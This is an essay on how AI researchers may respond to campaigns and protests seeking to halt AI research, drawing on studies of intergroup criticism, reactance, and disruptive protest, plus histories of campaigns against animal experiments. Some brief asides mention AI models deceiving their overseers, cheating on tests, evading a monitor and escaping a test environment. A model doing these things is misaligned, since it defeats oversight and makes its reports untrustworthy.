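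The attached gamers mostly criticized the alarming study's methods, saying for example that it had too few participants. Nauroth and colleagues had anticipated this. For some students the alarming result came from brain scans and the reassuring one from a behavioural test of aggression, and for the others it was the reverse, so a real weakness in one of the methods can't explain the pattern. An AI researcher might do something similar when she calls an experiment on deceptive models contrived. She may sincerely believe it, and still not object to an equally contrived experiment that reports a model behaved well.

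A more charitable explanation is that someone who has played violent games for years without harm has reason to find the alarming result surprising, and it is sensible to check surprising results more carefully. *Gamers against science* (2014), an earlier paper by Nauroth's group, found that attachment to gamers as a group helped explain how gamers judged the research, even after accounting for their beliefs about the effects of games and how much they played. So prior beliefs probably don't explain the whole pattern, although a questionnaire can measure them only roughly.

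The other evidence on gamers is weaker. In a survey of 84 regular players in Germany, strongly attached players said they commented online more often if they thought the research showed harm, but the result was only just statistically significant. *Threat and Enhancement* (Lynch, Erxleben and Perreault, 2023) measured feelings and found that a message devaluing gamers in connection with a mass shooting upset the most attached players more than others.

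None of these players risked losing an income, and nobody asked them to stop playing. A campaign to halt AI research threatens a researcher's livelihood as well as her group's reputation, which should make her more defensive than the players were. Nauroth and colleagues note that some gamers may also have posted criticism strategically, to keep the research from leading to sales bans. AI researchers facing a bill in Congress have the same incentive, even if they feel no threat to their identity.

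### Criticism from outside the group

People take criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from a member, even when the words are identical. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) named this the intergroup sensitivity effect in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*. They gave Australians a script of a speaker criticising Australia, and said that the speaker was either Australian or foreign. The Australians tolerated the criticism surprisingly well from a compatriot but became defensive when it came from a foreigner. A second experiment found the same effect when university students were criticised as students. A third showed that people reacted this way because they thought the insider's criticism was more legitimate and constructive.

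In a follow-up two years later, the speaker called Australians racist, uncultured and intolerant of Asians. The University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004) reports that 5% of participants strongly disagreed when the speaker was Australian, compared with half when the speaker was English. An English critic who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much resistance as one who had never been there. Matthew Hornsey, who ran the study, concluded that people were reacting to the critic's motives. They assumed an Australian critic wanted to improve the country and a foreign one wanted to run it down.

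If the same holds for AI researchers, campaigners will gain little by learning more about the technology. Even an activist who has read widely on reinforcement learning may seem to want the field to fail. Campaigners for a halt also have a harder case to make than Hornsey's English critic did, because they openly want some of the research to end.

According to Hornsey's review *Why being right is not enough*, besides motive, people consider whether it was appropriate for this critic to speak at this time and in this manner, and whether agreeing would serve their own interests and the group's. Ruth might think the speaker at the gate is sincere and mostly right but still keep quiet because her manager is standing next to her.

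The effect has replicated, but it is much smaller than the Australian figures suggest. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, called most of the classic studies underpowered, meaning they had too few participants to measure such an effect reliably. The largest recent test is Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*. They showed 2,207 people in China, Canada and Japan comments describing people from a certain country as difficult to work with, each supposedly written by either a citizen of that country or a foreigner. The participants then decided how many lottery tickets the commenter deserved, and could withhold tickets only by giving up some of their own.

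| How much worse the foreign critic fared (in standard deviations) | Criticism of the participant's own country | Criticism of another country |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed less constructive | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Seemed more threatening | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Made a worse impression as a person | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Caused more anger | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Received fewer lottery tickets | 0.20 | 0.15 |

If the differences follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.32 means that roughly 63 people in 100 thought the compatriot more constructive and 37 the foreigner. An effect of 0.20 means a split of about 58 to 42. Outside critics are at a real disadvantage, but many people will still give them a fair hearing.

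The identity explanation does not easily account for the right-hand column of the table. People also marked down foreigners who criticised a country that neither they nor the critics belonged to, although they had no group to defend. Thürmer and McCrea had found the same in their 2021 experiment, where the effect was even larger among bystanders, contrary to their prediction. In the three-country experiment, attachment to one's country did not clearly strengthen the effect either. A simpler explanation is that most people consider it bad manners to criticise somebody else's group. Chinese participants were a partial exception, as they punished outside critics only when the target was China. If this explanation is right, a campaign that attacks AI researchers as a group may also lose some sympathy among people outside the field.

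### Is a former AI researcher still an insider?

Halt campaigns try to get around this problem by having former AI researchers speak for them. Suppose Daniel, who used to sit two desks from Ruth, has resigned and now speaks at the protest. The Australian follow-up suggests that whether he counts as an insider depends on whether his listeners still see him as one of them and believe he has their interests at heart, not on his expertise.

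Two findings suggest that Daniel would lose at least part of his advantage. Tarrant and Campbell, in *Responses to within‐group criticism*, found that people judged a critical member more harshly if that member had previously broken the group's norms. If Ruth's team prizes loyalty or discretion, Daniel broke a norm when he resigned in public. Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005), in *Keeping it in-house*, found that people thought it less appropriate for members to criticise the group in front of outsiders, and a street protest with cameras is highly public.

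Researchers may be less open to criticism from former colleagues when a campaign threatens their field. *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) reports three experiments in which insiders who criticized their group lost their whole advantage over outside critics when listeners felt that the group was under threat. Threat also made listeners suspicious of the insiders' motives. A campaign to halt AI research creates that threat when it starts to succeed, with bills in Congress and protesters outside labs. Former insiders would then be most persuasive to their old colleagues early on, before the campaign has any power.

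Nobody has tested how a group responds to a former member who leads a protest against it, so this remains a prediction. The prediction also depends on which group the listener has in mind. Ruth may count Yoshua Bengio as an insider because he is a machine-learning researcher, even though he has never worked at her company. Daniel could likewise present himself as a fellow engineer rather than a former employee.

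An insider's criticism can also hurt more. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* discusses an earlier experiment in which people reacted more emotionally and defensively to a negative verdict on themselves when it came from their own group than when it came from another. This is probably because people care more about what their own group thinks of them. Hornsey's participants, by contrast, read criticism of their whole group. Ruth might welcome a colleague's doubts about the industry but be hurt if the same colleague called her own project indefensible.

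### Being told to stop

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. The handbook chapter *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* sets out its two assumptions. The first is that people believe they are free to do certain things. The second is that when something threatens or removes one of those freedoms, they often feel an urge to restore it, called reactance. They may do the forbidden thing, insist on their right to do it, or turn against whoever made the demand. Brehm expected the urge to be stronger when the freedom matters more to the person.

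A campaign to halt AI research fits well with reactance theory, the idea that people resist perceived threats to their freedom. Choosing their own research questions is among the freedoms scientists value most, and "stop" leaves them less choice than "consider" or "be careful with". If the theory is right, a pause that takes effect only if rivals agree should provoke less reactance than a ban. A researcher who already wants her employer to slow down may not feel any loss of freedom.

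Researchers measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message, an approach that Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis supported. The meta-analysis *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Messages with more controlling language, such as "you must", were associated with more anger (a correlation of 0.21) and more negative thoughts (0.17). Anger and negative thoughts were each associated with less persuasion (−0.23 and −0.18).

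Multiplying the links gives a rough estimate of how much controlling language reduces persuasion. The effect is about −0.05 through anger (0.21 × −0.23) and about −0.03 through negative thoughts. Both are small, and the calculation assumes that anger prevents persuasion, whereas people may get angry partly because they already disagree. Reactance did not differ significantly between messages that stressed the gains from complying and those that stressed the losses from refusing.

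*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The results broadly supported Brehm's theory but varied widely between studies, partly with the participants' age and gender and the kind of sample. Health campaigns typically threaten a small freedom, such as having another drink. The theory predicts a stronger reaction from a researcher whose career is at stake, though this is an extrapolation. Poor arguments and personal insults also produce anger and negative thoughts, so a researcher angered by a leaflet might be defending her freedom or might simply be reacting to the leaflet's poor quality.

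### The feeling of being judged

People sometimes resent others who behave better than they do, even if those others have said nothing. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) asked meat-eaters for words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave at least some negative ones. The words were more negative among those who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior.

That correlation might only mean that people who dislike vegetarians also think them smug. Minson and Monin therefore ran a second study that varied the order of the questions. Some participants rated vegetarians first, and others first imagined how vegetarians would judge them. Those who imagined the judgement first gave lower ratings. No vegetarian had reproached them, so they were responding to a reproach they expected.

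Most meat-eaters think of themselves as decent people, and a vegetarian's choice threatens that self-image by implying that eating meat is wrong. Meat-eaters can protect it by deciding that vegetarians are preachy and not worth listening to. AI researchers are in a similar position when a colleague gives up capabilities work on principle. Bengio's account of how painful it is to doubt one's life's work suggests that they would be tempted to protect themselves in the same way. Campaigners for a halt usually say outright that the work is wrong, as the speaker outside Ruth's office did.

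The way campaigners justify themselves may affect how much reproach people expect from them. *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* (Judge, Fernando and Tan, 2019) compared a vegan who spoke of moral duty with one who spoke of consequences. Participants expected more reproach from the first and thought less of that vegan. For an AI campaigner, the equivalent choice is between saying "it is wrong to build this" and "this could go badly, and nobody knows how to prevent it".

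*Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve* (Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers, 2021) reports two studies in which people were more motivated to improve, and more often said they had changed their behaviour, after criticism of their competence than after criticism of their morality. This was true whether the critic came from inside or outside their group. Criticism of competence suits AI safety unusually well. For example, a campaigner can tell an engineer that her monitoring system misses a certain kind of deception, and she could start work on the problem the next day. But opposition to the research itself is hard to put in those terms. If the campaigner believes the whole project is immoral, the engineer will probably guess that.

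### Can criticism push people the other way?

These findings concern how people feel about a critic, and they do not show that criticism makes people believe the opposite. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some American conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction that said it had not. This "backfire effect" became famous, but Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested for it on 52 political issues, in five experiments with more than 10,000 people. They reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that no correction they tested produced it. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side.

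Anger at a critic and disagreement with the criticism can also vary separately within a single experiment. In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre gave 118 University of Wyoming students a comment saying that the university's students lacked culture and diversity. The comment supposedly came from either a fellow student or a student at a rival university in Colorado. The students had five minutes to divide between writing a reply and solving word puzzles.

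When the critic was from Colorado, the students spent 129 seconds on the reply instead of 90 and solved 3.7 puzzles instead of 5.2. The share who attacked the critic rose from 3% to 21%, yet these students disagreed with the comment no more than the others did. In a second experiment, Thürmer and colleagues had 153 German students read a supposed American's view that Europeans are arrogant and old-fashioned, and found less agreement with the outsider. In a third, with 123 students, they again found more attacks on the outsider and no clear difference in agreement. Students were therefore more hostile to the outside critic in all three experiments, but clearly agreed less with the criticism only in the second.

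Students also put less effort into defending their group when they had a rewarding alternative. In the third experiment, each puzzle they solved earned a ticket in a draw for a gift card, and the source of the comment no longer clearly affected how long they spent replying. AI researchers have demanding jobs, so although some will argue with protesters online at length, many may dismiss the campaign and go back to work.

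For halt campaigns, this means that a researcher could leave a protest disliking the protesters but slightly more worried about AI. A survey would record a backlash if it measured only opinions of the protesters, and a success if it measured only concern about the risk. Wood and Porter's result is limited here because they tested corrections of fact, while halt campaigners also ask people to sign a statement, change jobs or support a law. A researcher can accept every fact in a speech and still become less willing to be associated with the speaker. Experiments on protest tactics are more informative about that kind of support.

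### What makes people less defensive

If people attack criticism to protect their group's standing, raising that standing another way should make them less defensive. Nauroth and colleagues tested this in their third study, with 459 students who played games. All of them took an easy word test and read the alarming study about violent games. The researchers then told some that gamers as a group had scored above average on the test, told others that they had personally scored above average, and gave the rest no feedback.

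Among gamers who received no feedback, each point on the six-point attachment scale multiplied the odds of posting only criticism by about 1.7. Among those who had heard that gamers were good at the test, attachment had no significant effect. Personal praise led to somewhat fewer negative comments overall, but the more attached gamers still posted more of them. This suggests that strongly attached gamers were defending the group more than themselves.

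Praise for the group, however, changed only what the students posted in public, not their private rating of the study. Thürmer and colleagues found something similar in their last two experiments. Students who first had a chance to affirm their group's good points no longer neglected their own task to argue with an outsider. The website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) carries advice that follows from such work, which is to ask people about unrelated good things in their group before a political argument.

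A campaigner could try this by opening with what AI has done for medicine or mathematics. But in Nauroth's study the praise came from a seemingly neutral test, and the same words may sound like a sales technique to researchers when they come from somebody who wants to shut down their laboratory. Praise for AI research also bears on the argument itself, because it could remind researchers of the benefits a halt would prevent.

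Adelman and Dasgupta found that when participants felt their group was under threat, a reminder that dissent and free speech matter made criticism more persuasive. This remedy seems easier to transfer, since academics and many engineers already value dissent and free speech. A company could apply it by telling staff that it wants to hear objections, and would be more credible on the subject than a protester.

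Criticism is more effective on average when it comes from a member of the group. The three-country experiment suggests a gain of about a fifth to a third of a standard deviation, with a smaller gain or none if the group feels under attack. A campaign can use this when choosing its speakers, but a respected speaker cannot make a demand succeed if most researchers oppose it.

### Baum's case for persuading AI researchers

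*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, by the risk researcher Seth Baum (2017), applied this kind of psychology to AI before any of the present campaigns existed. Baum distinguished extrinsic measures, the rules and incentives that outsiders impose on researchers, from intrinsic measures, which encourage researchers to want safe and beneficial AI. Most proposals were extrinsic, but he argued that intrinsic measures matter at least as much, because researchers' reactions to a rule can determine whether it works.

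He gave the example of laws that require people to clean up after their dogs, which succeed with hardly any enforcement because most owners agree with them. But he said a ban on burning the American flag might lead to more flag burning, because people would do it in protest. A law to halt AI research could resemble either, depending on what researchers think of it.

Baum suggested four ways to change what researchers think. Campaigners can cultivate social norms, so that researchers expect one another to care about consequences. They can also choose messengers whom researchers respect, frame the message to appeal to them, and stigmatize AI that doesn't benefit society. The experiments on criticism support the advice on messengers and, to some extent, on framing. Stigma is riskier, because Minson and Monin's results suggest that people who feel judged will think worse of whoever judges them,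 and an engineer may take a stigma on her product as a stigma on herself.

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) describes the norms that a campaign would face. Baum wrote that AI researchers tend to value work for its intellectual merit and to regard its effects on society as somebody else's job. Talk of superintelligence seemed untestable to them, and some resented any mention of it because they feared for the field's reputation after earlier cycles of hype and disappointment. That objection is much weaker now that the heads of the largest AI companies discuss superintelligence in public. Researchers probably still value intellectual merit, which favours campaigners who present safety as a hard technical problem.

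Baum based this on reading and on his dealings with researchers, and he took most of his examples from other fields, such as environmental protection, because there had been little research on AI. His argument also applies less to frontier development than to dog owners. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres that only a few companies can afford, so inspectors could watch the data centres without the goodwill of every engineer. They would still need experts to decide which systems the law covers and to recognise attempts to get around it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, for example, somebody would have to judge whether a system meets the human-level threshold, and the people best able to do so are those whose work the bill would restrict.

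### How to tell defensiveness from disagreement

Researchers who object to a halt aren't always being defensive. One who says that a pause in one country would hand the lead to another may be protecting her career, or she may have thought carefully about international competition, and she could use the same words in either case. Even a defensive objection can be correct. Scientists still dispute whether violent games cause aggression, so some of the gamers who attacked the alarming study may have had good reasons, whatever their motives.

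Reasoned disagreement should depend on the quality of the argument, while defensiveness should depend on things irrelevant to it, such as whether someone has complimented the group. A study can distinguish them by keeping the argument the same and varying something irrelevant, as Nauroth and colleagues did when they swapped the methods of their two studies. To test AI researchers, a team could write two short papers with identical methods, one reporting that a model deceived its overseers and the other that it did not. If practitioners who identify strongly with the field find more flaws in the first paper, and their prior beliefs about deception don't explain the difference, they are being defensive.

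The critic's identity is a harder case because it can be relevant. It is reasonable to trust an experienced engineer over a stranger on what a model can do. The study would have to vary expertise and group membership separately, for instance by attributing the same argument to a machine-learning professor who supports a halt, an equally qualified professor who has never taken a side, and an activist without technical training. It should also test both a sound and a flawed version of the argument. Researchers are judging the content if they accept the sound version and reject the flawed one whoever makes it, and judging the speaker if they accept even the flawed version from a colleague and reject even the sound one from an activist.

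Such a study should measure opinions of the critic, the risk and the demand separately, then measure them again some weeks later, when any anger has had time to fade. It would also need about 400 people in each of two groups to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between them. Past surveys of AI researchers had response rates between 4% and 15%, so even the simplest version would mean inviting roughly 5,000 to 20,000 practitioners.

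## Do disruptive protests turn people against a cause?

Disruptive protests usually make people think worse of the protesters. The protests reduce support for the cause less consistently, and they sometimes increase support for moderate groups with similar aims. Most of the evidence comes from bystanders, such as students and members of the public who read about a protest or saw it in the news. Engineers whose workplace is the target of a protest may react quite differently.

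### The activist's dilemma

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reported six experiments on extreme protest, defined as actions that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The participants, 3,399 in total according to the Spanish-language psychology site Psyciencia, judged movements whose tactics ranged from moderate to extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion, so dislike of one side of politics doesn't explain the results.

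Participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five of the six studies they also supported its central cause less, and Feinberg and colleagues found that this hardly depended on people's prior views on the issue. Extreme tactics put off even natural sympathisers, according to the news report *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020). For a halt campaign, these sympathisers include the third or more of AI researchers who would like slower progress.

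In the last three studies, Feinberg and colleagues also looked at why support fell. People considered the extreme actions immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less and therefore supported it less. This sequence is less certain than the overall result because the researchers controlled which protest people learned about but couldn't control who found it immoral. Someone who already felt distant from the activists might have condemned the blockade for that reason.

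Activists face a dilemma because extreme actions can reduce public support but also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. They may underestimate the loss of support. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the research, found that self-identified activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win the public over. Stop AI said it blockaded OpenAI to obstruct it and attract attention, and nothing in the six experiments suggests that a blockade would fail to do either.

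James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab and worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, objects to the design of the experiments. In a critique titled *Feinberg et al., 2020*, he points out that every participant learned about a protest, whether moderate or extreme. Outside the laboratory, most people never hear about a peaceful march, while a blockade makes the news. A blockade could therefore win more supporters even if it persuades a smaller share of those who hear about it.

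This argument works only if a blockade has some positive effect on the people it reaches. Suppose a march wins over 2 in every 100 people who hear about it and a blockade wins over 1 in 100. If 10,000 people hear about the march and 500,000 about the blockade, the march gains 200 supporters and the blockade gains 5,000. But if the blockade puts off 1 person in 100, it loses 5,000 supporters, and the publicity has made things worse. To find out which happens, researchers have to compare people who hear about a disruptive protest with people who hear about none.

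*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British trial that compared 2,573 people who had just read a news article about a disruptive environmental protest with 649 who hadn't. The researchers collected every mainstream article about such protests over two years and drew 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. Because the articles were real, they included whatever hostility the newspapers had shown towards the protesters. Reading one made the environment come to mind more readily as an issue, but people answered straight after reading, when the subject was bound to be on their minds.

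Publicity helps a campaign much less among AI practitioners than among voters, because most practitioners already know the arguments about AI risk. A blockade may at least tell the voters it annoys that the issue exists. One that annoys as many machine-learning engineers loses just as much goodwill but raises little awareness, though it might still start a conversation among engineers who had each been worrying alone.

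If engineers see a protest only in the news, their view of it will also depend on how journalists describe it. Testori (2026) found in *Do Words Matter* that people's opinions of climate activism were associated with both the framing of news coverage and the activists' tactics. Those opinions were in turn associated with support for climate action that requires people to give something up.

### How radicals can help moderates

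The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the way radicals change support for a movement's moderates. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine about protest movements, Haines studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that moderate organisations benefited when radical action was at its height. Donors may have seen them as the reasonable alternative. But civil rights also dominated the news when radical action peaked, so moderate organisations might have received some of the money even without the radicals.

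Experiments can rule out that kind of coincidence. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, gave participants the same description of a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, but varied what they learned about a more radical group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics, participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison, and identified with them and supported them more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

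If that holds for AI, Stop AI would make PauseAI, which wants a conditional pause, look more reasonable by blocking OpenAI's entrance, but not simply by demanding a permanent ban.

The effect has also appeared around a real protest, when the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people in nationally representative polls before and after. Within two weeks, increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with stronger identification with, and support for, Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group.

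The survey is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments because researchers could not randomly assign people to hear about the M25 protests. A United Nations climate summit in the same month could have drawn attention to both groups at once. Still, the survey and the experiments have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion.

*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports more mixed results. Participants read fake newspaper articles about protests that were either completely non-violent or included radicals. In the first experiment, 485 people read about a British campaign against a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and the presence of radicals increased support for the moderates. In the second, 455 people read about an American movement against fracking, and the presence of radicals instead reduced support for the radicals themselves. People who sympathised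 with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics, so worried AI researchers might react more strongly to a blockade than their indifferent colleagues.

### Why both effects can occur at once

The activist's dilemma and the radical flank effect concern support for different groups. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 200 support a group that blocks roads and 400 support a moderate group with the same aims. After a blockade, support for the road-blockers might fall to 150 while support for the moderates rises to 440, so whether a poll shows a backlash would depend on which group it covers. The same person can contribute to both changes by turning against the road-blockers and deciding to support the moderates. Willer and Feinberg worked on both sets of experiments, so the findings don't come from rival researchers.

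The moderates can gain only if people can tell them apart from the disruptive protesters. This may be hard for a member of the public who has heard of neither PauseAI nor Stop AI and sees "AI protesters" in a headline. Practitioners are more likely to know the difference, or to have a colleague who does. They might also compare the protesters with moderates in their own company or field, such as a safety team or the employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing. A colleague who asks for an extra month of testing seems easy to work with compared with somebody chained to the door. But people could equally start calling her one of the protesters, which Anton Leicht feared would happen to AI safety organisations.

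The effect on the cause is less clear. Feinberg and colleagues found that extreme protest usually reduced support for the cause, but two climate experiments did not find this. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that Nylund and colleagues gave descriptions of climate protests to 178 Australian psychology students and a politically representative sample of 511 people in Britain. The protesters either held placards at a peaceful rally, in the moderate versions, or blockaded and spray-painted property, in the extreme ones. Participants considered the extreme protesters more immoral, identified with them less and supported their group less.

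Yet the team found no evidence that extreme tactics reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action. One of the researchers told Anthropocene Magazine that disruptive protests "may help raise awareness and motivate some people to act". However, a study with samples of this size could easily miss a small loss of support.

The climate experiments may differ from the earlier ones because most people had an opinion on climate change long before they read about the protests. If people with settled opinions are less likely to turn against a cause, AI campaigners risk losing more support among the public, who are still making up their minds, than among researchers, most of whom have already thought about the risks. But Feinberg and colleagues found that people's earlier views made little difference, which is some evidence against this explanation.

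### What moves the public to act on AI

What campaigners protest about also seems to matter a good deal. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI. The Lab then measured how willing they were to act. A technology founder summarised the results in the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Environmental harms scored 100 on the Lab's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

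A score of 100 presumably marks the most effective topic, with the others scaled against it, so the index doesn't show how many more people one topic would bring out than another. Participants could also take real action, and more than a quarter signed a petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in a story in which everyone dies.

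The founder who wrote the essay sees the same pattern outside the trial. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, about six times the turnout at PauseAI's largest march. The comparison is unfair because marching takes far more effort than signing a petition.

Talk of extinction can evidently change what people think, even if it doesn't make them act. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi report three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made readers more concerned about catastrophe, and the readers stayed just as worried about present-day problems.

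Social Change Lab found the same gap in a later trial, this time on the right to protest. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, tested five kinds of message on 3,493 British adults. All five made attitudes more favourable than an unrelated text did, but only three made people more willing to act. Examples of successful protests increased action the most but had the smallest effect on attitudes. They raised by 2 percentage points the share of people who clicked through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP. Willingness to act is therefore a poor guide to whether a message has changed people's minds.

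The AI trial also did not measure what researchers think. The Lab designed this work to help campaigners mobilise the public. In the Lab's funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its director planned to test messages with the British and American public and interview 20 to 30 movement leaders, funders and advocates. The actions he had in mind were signing petitions and joining campaign groups. Ruth could do more for safety by changing teams or objecting to a project, and petition signatures don't measure either.

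The ranking of topics might look different among AI engineers. An engineer who plots the growth of training runs for a living is used to exponential curves, and her own role is obvious because she is helping to build AI. Avoiding thoughts of death may be the only barrier on Trippenbach and colleagues' list that applies to her as much as to anyone else.

Campaigners face a harder choice about whether to stir up anger. If anger brings the public out, a campaign has good reason to make people angry at AI companies, including the one where Ruth works. But a speech that draws a crowd to her office could be the one least likely to get her to come down and talk. A campaign that needs votes may reasonably accept that loss, but it shouldn't expect the same speech to recruit engineers.

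### Bystanders and targets

The participants in all of these studies were bystanders, or people reading as bystanders, giving their opinions of a protest against somebody else. None were targets of the protest, such as the staff of a laboratory that animal rights activists had surrounded or oil workers whose terminal Just Stop Oil had blocked. Applying the results to AI company employees therefore takes some guesswork, and not all the differences between employees and bystanders suggest that employees would be more hostile.

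Practitioners know more about AI than bystanders do, so they are harder to impress and quicker to notice mistakes. If a placard gives a wrong figure for the water a data centre uses, most passers-by won't notice, but an engineer might, and she may then discount the accurate placard beside it. Knowledge can also help a campaign. An engineer who has watched a model cheat on its tests doesn't need to take a protester's word that this happens, and she can judge the claim separately from the person shouting it.

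Money also affects how people respond to a campaign. A Londoner who told a pollster they had warmed to Friends of the Earth after the M25 protests gave up nothing, but Ruth would lose her job under the ban on frontier training that she is asked to support. That gives her a reason to reject the demand however politely the campaigners make it. It also makes the content of the demand matter more to her than to a bystander. Simpson and colleagues found that an extreme agenda did not increase support for moderate groups, but their participants had no salary at stake. A demand for a permanent ban might well make a conditional pause more appealing to Ruth.

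Just Stop Oil delayed drivers on the M25, but it was mainly accusing the government and the oil industry. Protesters at an AI company's gate may be delaying the same people they accuse. Bystanders in the experiments withdrew support because they thought the protesters were immoral. Ruth would also hear the protesters call her immoral, which would threaten her identity and freedom, and such threats make people defensive. She would probably judge the protesters more harshly than a bystander would, though she might still wonder later whether they were right.

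Another difference favours the campaigners. A person in an online experiment reads about a protest once, for a minute or two, and can't reply, while Ruth may pass the same protesters every Friday. By the fourth week she might have learned that one of them used to write compilers, or she might have started using the back entrance to avoid them.

### Testing protest on the people it targets

A campaign with many local chapters could help researchers measure the effect directly. Suppose it plans peaceful marches at 40 AI offices and university laboratories over six months. The researchers would randomly choose which 20 sites have their march in the first three months. They would survey practitioners at all 40 sites before any marches, and again after the first 20 but before the rest.

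The waiting sites matter because AI news changes opinions too. Suppose that before the marches, 20% of practitioners at both groups of sites would consider a job in safety. Over the next three months, a model escapes its test environment, and the news frightens practitioners everywhere. The figure rises to 22% at the sites that had a march and 26% at the sites still waiting, so the marches have lowered interest by 4 percentage points. A survey of the first 20 sites alone would have found a rise of 2 points, making the marches look successful.

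Forty sites is a small sample, and people at the waiting sites would hear about the marches from friends, which would make any effect look smaller than it is. Researchers also couldn't ethically assign illegal blockades at random. To test the effect of blockades, they would need a second study in which practitioners read a news report about either a march or a blockade, and a comparison group reads about something unrelated.

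The second study could also show why practitioners react as they do. Software engineers who don't work on AI would read the same reports, as a comparison group of technically minded bystanders. The practitioners' reports would vary in whether the protesters demand that companies keep paying their staff during a pause, and in whether they blame the company's directors or everyone who works there. If the demand for pay softens practitioners' reaction, concern about their livelihood is part of the explanation. If they mind the blockade much less when the protesters blame only the directors, part of their reaction comes from being blamed.

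Both studies should ask separately about the protesters, a moderate group, the risks of AI and the protesters' demand. They should also offer participants a real action, such as booking a conversation with a safety researcher or signing a letter, either by name or anonymously. If named signatures fell but anonymous ones didn't, that would suggest the protest had made people more cautious without changing their minds. In the field study, the researchers would have to keep in touch with anyone who resigned, so that they don't mistake a change in who remains for a change of mind.

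## What happened when scientists in other fields were asked to stop?

Biologists have faced calls to stop their research several times since the 1970s. Because they were the targets, their responses are a better guide to how AI practitioners respond than those of the bystanders in the protest experiments. Animal rights groups and opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops campaigned against biologists, while fellow scientists asked them to hold back in the disputes over recombinant DNA, dangerous viruses and mirror life.

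The history only partly fits the pattern of insiders persuading researchers and outsiders repelling them. Some outside campaigns ended research without convincing anyone who did it, and some appeals by scientists led their colleagues to organise in opposition.

### Three campaigns against animal experiments

In 1976 Henry Spira, a New York high school teacher, set out to end a study of cats at the American Museum of Natural History. Lester Aronson, a curator there, had spent about 15 years removing glands, nerves or brain tissue from cats to see how their sexual behaviour changed. Spira obtained Aronson's grant applications under the Freedom of Information Act and publicised the surgery they described. Wade (1976) reported in *Animal Rights* that demonstrators came almost every weekend for three months, and that letters of protest rose from 400 in June to about 1,500 in August.

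The museum was an easy target. It experimented on cats, which people keep as pets, the research was about sex, and most visitors had no idea that the museum did animal experiments. Even Aronson's critics conceded that he was no crueller than thousands of other researchers. The museum's response made things worse. It kept reporters out of the laboratory at first, and when it let them in and they found a room of lively, well-kept cats, some suspected that staff had tidied up the night before. When its government funder asked it to review its animal care, the museum appointed a committee that included Aronson.

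Aronson did not apply to renew his grant. He retired, and the museum soon dissolved his department. He was 66 and had already been planning to retire, so the campaign may only have hastened his departure. It didn't persuade him that his opponents were right. Pettit (2017), in *The great cat mutilation*, writes that Aronson never understood their ideology, and that museum staff dismissed them as an irrational relic of the Victorian age.

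A decade later the group Trans-Species Unlimited campaigned against Michiko Okamoto, a pharmacologist at Cornell University who studied drug addiction in cats. Cornell gave way and made her return a federal grant of $530,000. The group then campaigned against Ronald Wood, a psychologist at New York University who gave monkeys and rats crack cocaine to inhale, but his research continued.

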